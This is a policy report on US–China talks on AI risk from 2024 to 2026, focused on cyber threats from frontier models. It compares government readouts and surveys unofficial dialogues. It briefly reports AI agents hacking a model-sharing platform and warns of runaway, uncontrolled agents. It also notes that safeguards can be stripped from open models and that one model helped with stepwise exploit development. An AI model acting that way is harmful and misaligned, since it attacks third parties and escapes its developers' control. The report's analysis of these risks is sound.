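# US–China government talks on AI safety, and whether they can address cyber risk from frontier models

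## The two governments, the technology and the kinds of talks

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and each government treats the other as its chief rival in AI. Officials from the two countries met once to discuss the technology's risks, in Geneva in May 2024. After a gap of more than two years, the governments opened a new series of talks in September 2026, the AI dialogue (the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"). They also agreed on an incident channel, through which either can warn the other of a serious AI incident.

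Much of the urgency comes from computer security. AI models have become good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, skills that can help defenders repair systems or attackers break in. In DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute traces part of the momentum for talks to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released only to a limited group in 2026. By her account, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then grew worried about their own networks.

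### The models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and, given the right tools, move through a computer network. A model at the frontier is usually well behind it a year later.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts these three companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Late-2025 models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored within one point of one another on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and about seven points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Any promise Beijing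 makes about Chinese AI would therefore have to hold for many companies, because a rule that only one followed would not cover similar models from the others.

The two industries also release their models differently. Most American frontier models are closed, so customers reach them through the company's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut users off. Chinese developers have mostly pursued wide adoption of cheap, open models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But Alibaba has kept some Qwen models closed, OpenAI has released an open model, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America needs more open models.

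Three terms come up throughout the dispute.

- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it. Users who run it on their own machines can also strip out its safeguards, so a refusal built in by the developer holds only until someone removes it.
- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. It lets a developer pick up some of a stronger model's ability at far less than the cost of creating it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this to its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).
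- Export controls are rules requiring a government licence to sell listed goods to certain buyers. The goods that matter most for AI are advanced chips, because training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of them. The United States restricts which chips Chinese companies may buy.

### How far the Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones, and most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months.

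To get such a figure, evaluators give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and calculate how long ago an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model reaches now. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. That comparison covered only publicly released models, so stronger systems inside American companies would make the true gap wider. CAISI's next result, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks it matched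 Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag in hacking skill was about four months.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also found that open models lag behind. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks, though better than GLM-5.2.

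Accounts from the autumn disagree even about whether China's AI gap with the US is narrowing. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

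A percentage gap and a gap in months can both be right, because the percentage depends on which tests are included. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.9 for Mythos Preview. On an unpublished test of rewriting working programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against 80.1. Easy tests, which all strong models nearly complete, show little difference between them. Public tests may also have leaked into the training data. Months are the safer unit for policy, though still uncertain.

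Even a firm estimate of how far Chinese models lag today would not show how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider that scenario in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, dividing Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips and distillation, among other routes.

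The lag matters for cyber risk mostly in combination with open release. If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, a hacking ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards in spring could be free to download worldwide by autumn or soon after. Restricting a model gives people time to repair software, but it does not keep the ability out of circulation permanently. No agreement between governments can recall a model once people have copied it.

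### Access to the technology, and dangers in common

Two sorts of question run through US–China contacts on AI, and they call for different handling.

Some talks concern who gets the technology: which chips Chinese companies may buy, and whether they may train on the outputs of American models. On these questions, each government tends to see the other's gain as its own loss. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards this zero-sum outlook as the main problem.

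Other talks concern dangers that both countries face whoever is ahead. One is accidents, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer did not authorise or cannot stop. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another is crime, since a gang that downloads a capable model can attack companies in either country. A third is retaliation by mistake, because a government that finds an intruder in its power grid may take a criminal or a runaway agent for the other government.

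Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued for the incident channel on the grounds that neither government has to give up chips or trade secrets to warn the other about a runaway agent. He told Lim and Kok that the channel requires no prior strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agreed that such a channel is easy to achieve, but doubted that the two governments would use it well. He also expected it to have little effect on competition between companies, which have no part in the arrangement.

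Some questions concern both access and a common danger, such as whether China may use powerful American cyber tools to find its own weak points. Lee writes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing fears American firms will develop such tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. In the same forum, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, suggests that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses.

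Proposals to slow AI down also involve both safety and competition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds. He wrote that pacing the technology worldwide would need China's cooperation, and also that the United States should keep its chip restrictions. ABC News reports that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing objects to measures that would stop it catching up, whatever the stated reason. A warning line is much easier to keep separate from that dispute than a limit on development.

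### Forms of contact

Leaders' summits carry the most authority, because a president can commit the whole government, but they leave the least time for detail. In practice, a summit on a technical subject mostly gives officials permission to continue their work. Before Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, ABC News quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who thought a formal agreement was nearly impossible and also unnecessary. Sacks thought it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries.

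Official talks bring together ministers or civil servants who act on instructions. These officials can negotiate wording, and what they say commits their governments to some degree. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for official talks in New York on 20 September 2026.

Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track 2, is between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. They can try out ideas that a serving official could not raise without seeming to make an official offer. Their agreements are not binding, though their governments often hear about them afterwards. Retired officials also test ideas in public. At a Beijing defence conference in September 2026, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, urged the two countries to build up a dialogue on AI. His remarks hinted at what the Chinese government might welcome without committing it to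 anything.

A permanent working channel has named contacts and a set procedure, and it continues between meetings. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the two governments agreed to create two such bodies for economic matters, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, argues in the DigiChina forum that bodies like these may not increase trust but can make it harder for either side to surprise the other. The incident channel is both a permanent working channel and a confidence-building measure, a modest step meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces.

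What outsiders learn about any of these contacts depends on how the governments report them. Both governments negotiate the wording of a joint text, so each has accepted every sentence. A readout is one government's summary. That government chooses what to include and writes for audiences at home and abroad. The other government has not approved the readout and can later deny or ignore it. If the two governments' readouts agree on a point, that is fairly good evidence for it. If only one mentions it, the other government may have rejected the point or simply preferred not to publicize it, and readers usually cannot tell which.

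Remarks to the press are weaker still. After the New York meeting, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. His remark alone is evidence that the United States made a proposal, but not that China agreed to it or that the two sides had the same kind of incident in mind.

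### The offices involved

| Office | Its part in AI matters |
|---|---|
| US Treasury | Secretary Scott Bessent negotiates with China on economic questions and has spoken for the American side on the AI dialogue |
| US State Department | Conducts diplomacy and normally negotiates international agreements |
| US Commerce Department | Issues licences for chip exports; also houses CAISI, the model-testing centre |
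| White House | The president and advisers set policy across the departments and prepare summits |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts diplomacy and states China's public position on AI governance |
| China's Ministry of Commerce | Handles trade disputes and administers China's own export controls, such as those on rare earths |
| Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Oversees economic policy from above the ministries; Bessent's counterpart |

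Bessent and He have an unusually prominent role for a subject so close to national security. They already know each other and have their leaders' attention. They also negotiate over trade, which makes it easier for either government to use AI risk as leverage in trade talks, or trade as leverage in talks on AI. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the Treasury puts national security first but is less quick than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment.

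The Commerce Department handles both sorts of question. It decides which chips Chinese companies may buy, and its testing centre, CAISI, produces much of the public evidence on how dangerous Chinese models are. When CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when testers had it develop exploits step by step. Because the same department enforces the chip restrictions, a Chinese official reading CAISI's report has some reason to wonder whether its purpose is to assess risk or to support those restrictions.

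## The Geneva meeting of 2024 and the gap that followed

The first official talks on AI grew out of a summit between President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. The summit dealt mainly with other matters, and the two leaders agreed to reopen military contacts and work together against the drug trade. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contained one sentence on AI, in which both leaders "affirmed the need" to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same agreement in a very short item, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, found the formal Chinese statement vaguer than the American one and noted that the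 form and content of the talks remained unclear.

Six months passed before the two governments held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed to them in Beijing that April, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

The two governments announced the meeting in different terms. The White House (2024) promised an exchange of views on how each government understood the risks of advanced AI systems and sought to address them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the Chinese foreign ministry's longer agenda: technological risks, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The last item allowed China to complain about American chip restrictions, and US officials were already telling reporters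 that their technology policies were not negotiable.

American officials lowered expectations for the talks. One told reporters that they would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to NY1 (2024). Another said they should lay groundwork for later rounds, Radio Free Asia reported in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Another motive was to influence other countries. An official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that these countries would take the American approach to AI more seriously if they saw Washington engaging with Beijing on safety.

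### What happened in Geneva

The meeting took place behind closed doors, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) recorded that it ended without decisions or a joint statement. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two readouts. The White House (2024) published one, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America posted the other on its WeChat blog. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese readout.

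| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the delegations | Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department; no Chinese official by name | Yang Tao of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Center and Chhabra as co-chairs |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern |
| Main position | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy before countries can enjoy its benefits | AI should serve people, and the United Nations should lead in governing it |
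| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on AI |
| Further contact | Lines of communication on AI risk should stay open | Both sides will carry out what their leaders agreed in San Francisco |
| Cyber threats | Nothing | Nothing |

Each government left the other's complaint out of its own summary, and neither summary contains much about particular dangers. The Chinese side spoke of risks and opportunities in general. The only specific American worry the White House published was misuse, and the American spokesperson did not explain what sort of misuse the delegation had in mind. The Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* noted the tension between the two accounts.

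The two sides' wording differed slightly. The Chinese government's English website carried a CGTN report titled *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which implies a series, while the White House wrote only of "talks".

Later commentators have mostly blamed the poor result on the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same account and add that the talks drifted into politics and trade as a result.

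The delegation lists support this only in part. China sent people from six bodies, including two technical ministries, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI services. The mismatch was clearer between the lead officials. Yang was responsible for relations with North America and Oceania, while Chhabra and Center, as Karman Lucero pointed out in Project Syndicate, both worked mainly on emerging technology. A Geopolitechs commentary inferred that Beijing treated the meeting first as part of US–China relations, much as it treats climate talks, and second as a discussion of AI safety.

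MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military applications of AI. Neither readout supports this, although the State Department had been pressing China and Russia that spring to match an American declaration that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

### Whether cyber threats came up

The word "cyber" appears in neither readout except in the name of the Cyberspace Administration. If the delegations discussed hacking, they most likely did so under "misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Three months before Geneva, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported that hacking groups linked to China were using OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with scripts. An American official could well have had that in mind, but the phrase would equally cover surveillance, censorship or military use, and the White House never listed the misuses it meant.

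Even if cyber risk did come up in Geneva, the Americans would have raised it as an accusation against China. That would be harder to build on than a discussion of criminals or runaway agents using AI against both countries, because a Chinese diplomat who accepted the premise would be admitting guilt.

The omission was less strange in 2024 than it looks now. Models could already speed up a hacker's routine work, but nothing like Mythos would exist for nearly two more years. Governments also had other forums for disputes about hacking, and American officials then treated cyber issues and AI as separate subjects. In August 2024, US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan met General Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of China's Central Military Commission, in Beijing. According to a transcript published by the White House (2024), Sullivan told a press conference that such a meeting let each side hear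 the other on subjects including cyber issues. He discussed AI separately, as a matter of safety and risk talks.

### Why no second round followed

Three months after Geneva, both governments still planned to meet again. Sullivan told the Beijing press conference that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". The Chinese summary of his meetings with Wang Yi, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, was firmer, stating that the two sides had agreed to arrange a video call between regional military commanders and a second round of the AI dialogue in good time. The commanders spoke on 10 September. The second AI round never took place, although Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

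One American explanation is poor preparation. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in Barack Obama's White House and now directs the China centre at Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not done the groundwork, so each delegation arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting might achieve. He wants both sides to settle these things before the next meeting.

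In public statements in 2024, Chinese officials repeated the complaint about US restrictions that Yang's delegation had made in Geneva, but they did not link it to the lack of another round of talks. Wang Yi raised the complaint with Sullivan in August, telling him that the United States should stop its economic and technological suppression of China. Sullivan gave the administration's standard defence that its controls were narrow and aimed at national security. He told reporters afterwards that the Chinese position was the same in private as in public. The US government tightened its chip rules again that December.

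Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who does not speak for the government, takes part in unofficial talks. She said in a webinar, published as Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), that new sanctions make the next meeting harder to hold. Official talks are probably at least as sensitive to sanctions as academic ones.

Hass's explanation accounts well for the thin results of Geneva and less well for the gap afterwards. A better second meeting could have repaired a bad first one, and both governments said in August 2024 that they wanted one, but they lacked time. Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race in July, and officials in Beijing had little reason to invest in detailed talks with an administration that would be gone by January. That last point is an inference. When reporters asked Sullivan whether the Chinese were nervous about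 the transition, he said only that they recognised elections as sensitive periods.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and a tariff war took up most of that year's diplomacy. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, calls the whole period a two-year freeze.

### Agreement at the United Nations, and a line from Busan

The two governments found it easier to agree at the UN General Assembly in New York than in Geneva. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and on 1 July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution alongside more than a hundred other countries, and both were adopted without a vote.

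Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian uses of AI. They also show what each government wanted from other countries. The American text focused on safeguards. The Chinese text included a call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats can quote against export controls. The Geneva meeting took place almost eight weeks after the Assembly adopted the American text and almost seven weeks before it adopted the Chinese one. Both delegations drew on this material there. The Americans talked about trustworthy systems and benefits for developing countries, and the Chinese talked about the UN's leading role.

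The resolutions offer very little basis for handling cyber risk. A government can support both without sharing information with its rival, testing any model or answering the other side's calls. They were useful because they showed that each country would put its name to the other's text on AI in a year when relations were poor.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They mostly discussed trade, including tariffs, rare earths, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House fact sheet on the resulting deal had nothing about AI talks. Trump told reporters that chips had come up, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. On the published evidence, China expressed interest in cooperating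 on AI, but the two sides made no arrangement to follow it up. The leaders made one only at their next summit, in Beijing in May 2026.

### The talks that continued

For those two years, people outside government did most of the US–China talking about AI risk, and some of them worried about what Washington was missing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going", including its failures (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also wanted the US government to know which Chinese weaknesses it could exploit.

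The longest-running series of talks on AI and national security is between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began after a conference in Beijing in July 2019, when people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre. The first round followed in October. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), two foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The talks moved online during the pandemic, and by January 2025 the teams had held 11 rounds.

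Participants in the 2025 webinar said they got past set speeches by keeping the meetings private and publishing nothing for the first few years. Early on, each side also wrote memos on how AI systems fail and sent them to the other. Chris Meserole, who helped found the series at Brookings, thought these memos were among the most useful things they did. If American planners believe that Chinese planners do not understand the technology's faults and will rush a system into service, they have a reason to skip safeguards themselves. A Chinese memo listing those faults weakens that reason, at least for the planners who read it.

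Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then designed war games in which an AI-enabled weapon does something nobody intended. She wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country's weapon it was. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared.

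The teams also spent years on a glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said they worked on phrases such as "meaningful human control" partly to find out why the two sides defined them differently. The teams modelled the glossary on one of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had issued in 2022 after, by Xiao's count, ten years of discussion.

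Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who took part in the games, compared AI safety with the long diplomatic effort to set rules for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Because nobody could easily verify what a state had done, he said, diplomats ended up accusing one another of breaking the rules. He thought AI safety a better starting point because it is more technical and because no government wants a system out of control. His argument works for accidents but less well for deliberate hacking by states, where AI raises the same problem of verification.

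On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, described his seven years in the dialogue series. He said that the two governments do not trust each other and that the dialogue has never required trust, because it depends on shared interests such as keeping dangerous biological and hacking abilities away from terrorists and criminals. He defended unofficial talks mainly on practical grounds. Serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or fifty-page studies, he said, so outsiders can do that work and pass on what seems useful, while governments keep "total deniability" and can ignore all of it.

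Edelman had also noticed that Chinese counterparts were now complaining, as Americans have for decades, that technology moves faster than their government. He thought the change was significant. Hass, who has been in the same meetings, described progress as jagged, with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden advance.

A separate US–China group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the Geneva meeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was among the Americans and spoke about it to DefenseScoop (2024). Another series, on the digital economy, held its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, and its members were discussing semiconductors while Trump and Xi met in Busan. Their conclusions are in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*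 (2025).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together mostly scientists from China, North America and Europe. Their leading figures have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One concerned systems able to carry out, on their own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Chinese and Western scientists had therefore signed a text treating AI-driven hacking as a common danger two months before the Geneva meeting, but neither government's readout of that meeting mentioned the subject.

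### What reached the governments

The participants' best claim to influence concerns nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, said in the webinar that the two teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle in Lima. The order of events is consistent with his account, but American diplomats had been pushing the same idea through official channels since at least the spring of 2024. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) recommended it as the next topic a week after Geneva, and AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting itself with producing the pledge. Given these other possible sources, one can safely say only that the unofficial talks had made the wording familiar to Chinese and American experts before their presidents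 used it.

Such questions are hard to settle because an official who picks up an idea from a private meeting has good reasons not to say where it came from. Edelman counts this deniability among the format's advantages.

The glossary has been published, so any official preparing for talks can read it. It is not publicly known whether anyone in either government has used it in a negotiation.

Proposals for the two governments to warn each other of AI accidents followed a similar path. In an article of 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She proposed ways for the governments to communicate about AI incidents, among other narrow steps. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also called for incident reporting and early warning. In September, Xiao (2026) wrote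 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. The governments were then weeks away from agreeing on an incident channel.

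## The AI dialogue of 2026: Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen

Official contact on AI resumed in May 2026, when Trump travelled to Beijing. The two governments discussed AI at four meetings over the next six months.

| Meeting | On the table | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | "Guardrails", and keeping powerful models away from non-state actors | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks |
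| New York, 20 September | An American proposal for incident warnings | First session of the talks; no announced agreement |
| Washington, 23–25 September | The same proposal, now before the two leaders | Agreement to establish the AI dialogue and the incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 18–19 November | Safeguards before release, human authority, incident warnings | No separate session of the AI dialogue on public record |

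### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. In a CNBC interview, Bessent announced that the two "A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (here mainly criminals and terrorists). This was the closest the summit came to a plan for cyber risk. Lawder's Reuters report on the interview put the talks in the context of the software security flaws that Mythos had exposed.

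Bessent also told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that it was "of utmost importance" for the country to keep its lead. Lee's account in the DigiChina forum suggests another motive, since Chinese officials had by then begun to worry about their own networks.

Trump was less definite. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduced an exchange in which Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. Trump replied that he and Xi had talked about it and that it "could be". He then said it was hard to put on guardrails while competing, but a moment later he said "we want to have some guardrails". He spent most of the answer talking about how far ahead the United States was.

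Neither government included any of this in its first official account of the summit. Wang Yi briefed the press at length on 15 May, and China's foreign ministry published the transcript as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Wang listed eight fields in which the presidents wanted more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but not AI. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet the White House released two days later, does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods and the supply of four named minerals.

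China confirmed the agreement on 19 May, when a reporter asked about it at the foreign ministry's daily briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments". In the Agence France-Presse story, published by The Star as *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), he said they agreed "to launch an intergovernmental dialogue". Guo spoke in Chinese, so the difference probably comes from translation rather than a dispute about what the leaders did.

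Accounts of the summit differ on whether the leaders launched a dialogue or only discussed one. The evidence fits something in between. Bessent and Guo, speaking for opposite sides, both said official talks would follow, but neither gave a date, a list of delegates or an agenda, and no session took place in Beijing. The White House had still made no formal announcement when Geopolitechs wrote about Guo's briefing.

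The omission from the American fact sheet is weak evidence about whether the agreement was real. Washington wrote the fact sheet for "American workers, farmers, and industry", and an intention to talk about guardrails would have offered those readers no measurable benefit. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that the two governments also differed that week on the details of commercial deals, geopolitics and the next steps for rare earth controls. They agreed most closely about the new bodies for managing trade. The AI talks eventually began alongside that trade work.

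### A slow summer

In July Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI. Asked to respond, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said on 24 July that China was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Lin gave no date, although ten weeks had passed since the summit.

The first public sign of a scheduled session came from Washington. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the United States was ready to discuss shared risks in AI talks that weekend. The emphasis had changed since Geneva, where the American delegation complained of China's misuse of AI, and since May, when Bessent spoke mostly of the American lead.

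### New York: the first session

Bessent, He Lifeng and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Their talks were mostly commercial. According to *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026), they worked on starting up the Board of Trade, through which each side would identify possible tariff cuts on non-strategic goods.

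Bessent told reporters that evening that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as in any cross-border activity (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press).

Greer added that American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). According to the headline, the warning proposal would go to the summit for consideration, so the New York talks had not settled it. The next morning, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

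The Chinese readout covered AI in a single sentence, which China Daily used as the basis for its headline. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) carries the Xinhua text, which names the three principals, repeats the usual principles of mutual respect and win-win cooperation, and ends by noting that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

George Chen told the Associated Press that the initial outcome was a notification mechanism, which set a precedent other countries might follow. This was premature, because only the Americans had described a mechanism that day, and they had called it a proposal. Within a week, both governments had announced a mechanism.

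### Why China called it the "first" dialogue

Four days after the New York talks, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. This looks like a mistake, since the two governments had met in Geneva in May 2024 and Xinhua had called that meeting the first.

In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesman says that the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". "First" therefore refers to talks under that mechanism, a series of trade negotiations led by Bessent and He Lifeng that had never dealt with AI in this way before. New York was its eighth round. Headlines left out the reference to the mechanism, and some American coverage repeated the shortened claim.

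The wording also reflects that the spokesman was speaking for the Commerce Ministry, for which New York was the first such meeting. Wang Yi's May briefing describes two working channels between the countries, one for politics and diplomacy and one for economics and trade. The foreign ministry ran the Geneva meeting through the first channel, and Geopolitechs does not list the Commerce Ministry among the Chinese bodies that supported it.

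It is less clear whether Beijing regards the new talks as a continuation of Geneva. On 29 September, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokesperson used the name "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", which Chinese officials had also given the Geneva series. The American side has shown no sign of wanting to carry anything over from a meeting held under Biden.

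### Washington: two texts compared

Xi arrived in Washington on Wednesday 23 September, met Trump on Thursday and left on Friday. The White House published its version of the results late on Friday night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI and summarises much of the rest. Xinhua published China's version on Saturday in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items.

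| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
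| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Basis of the relationship | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop one |
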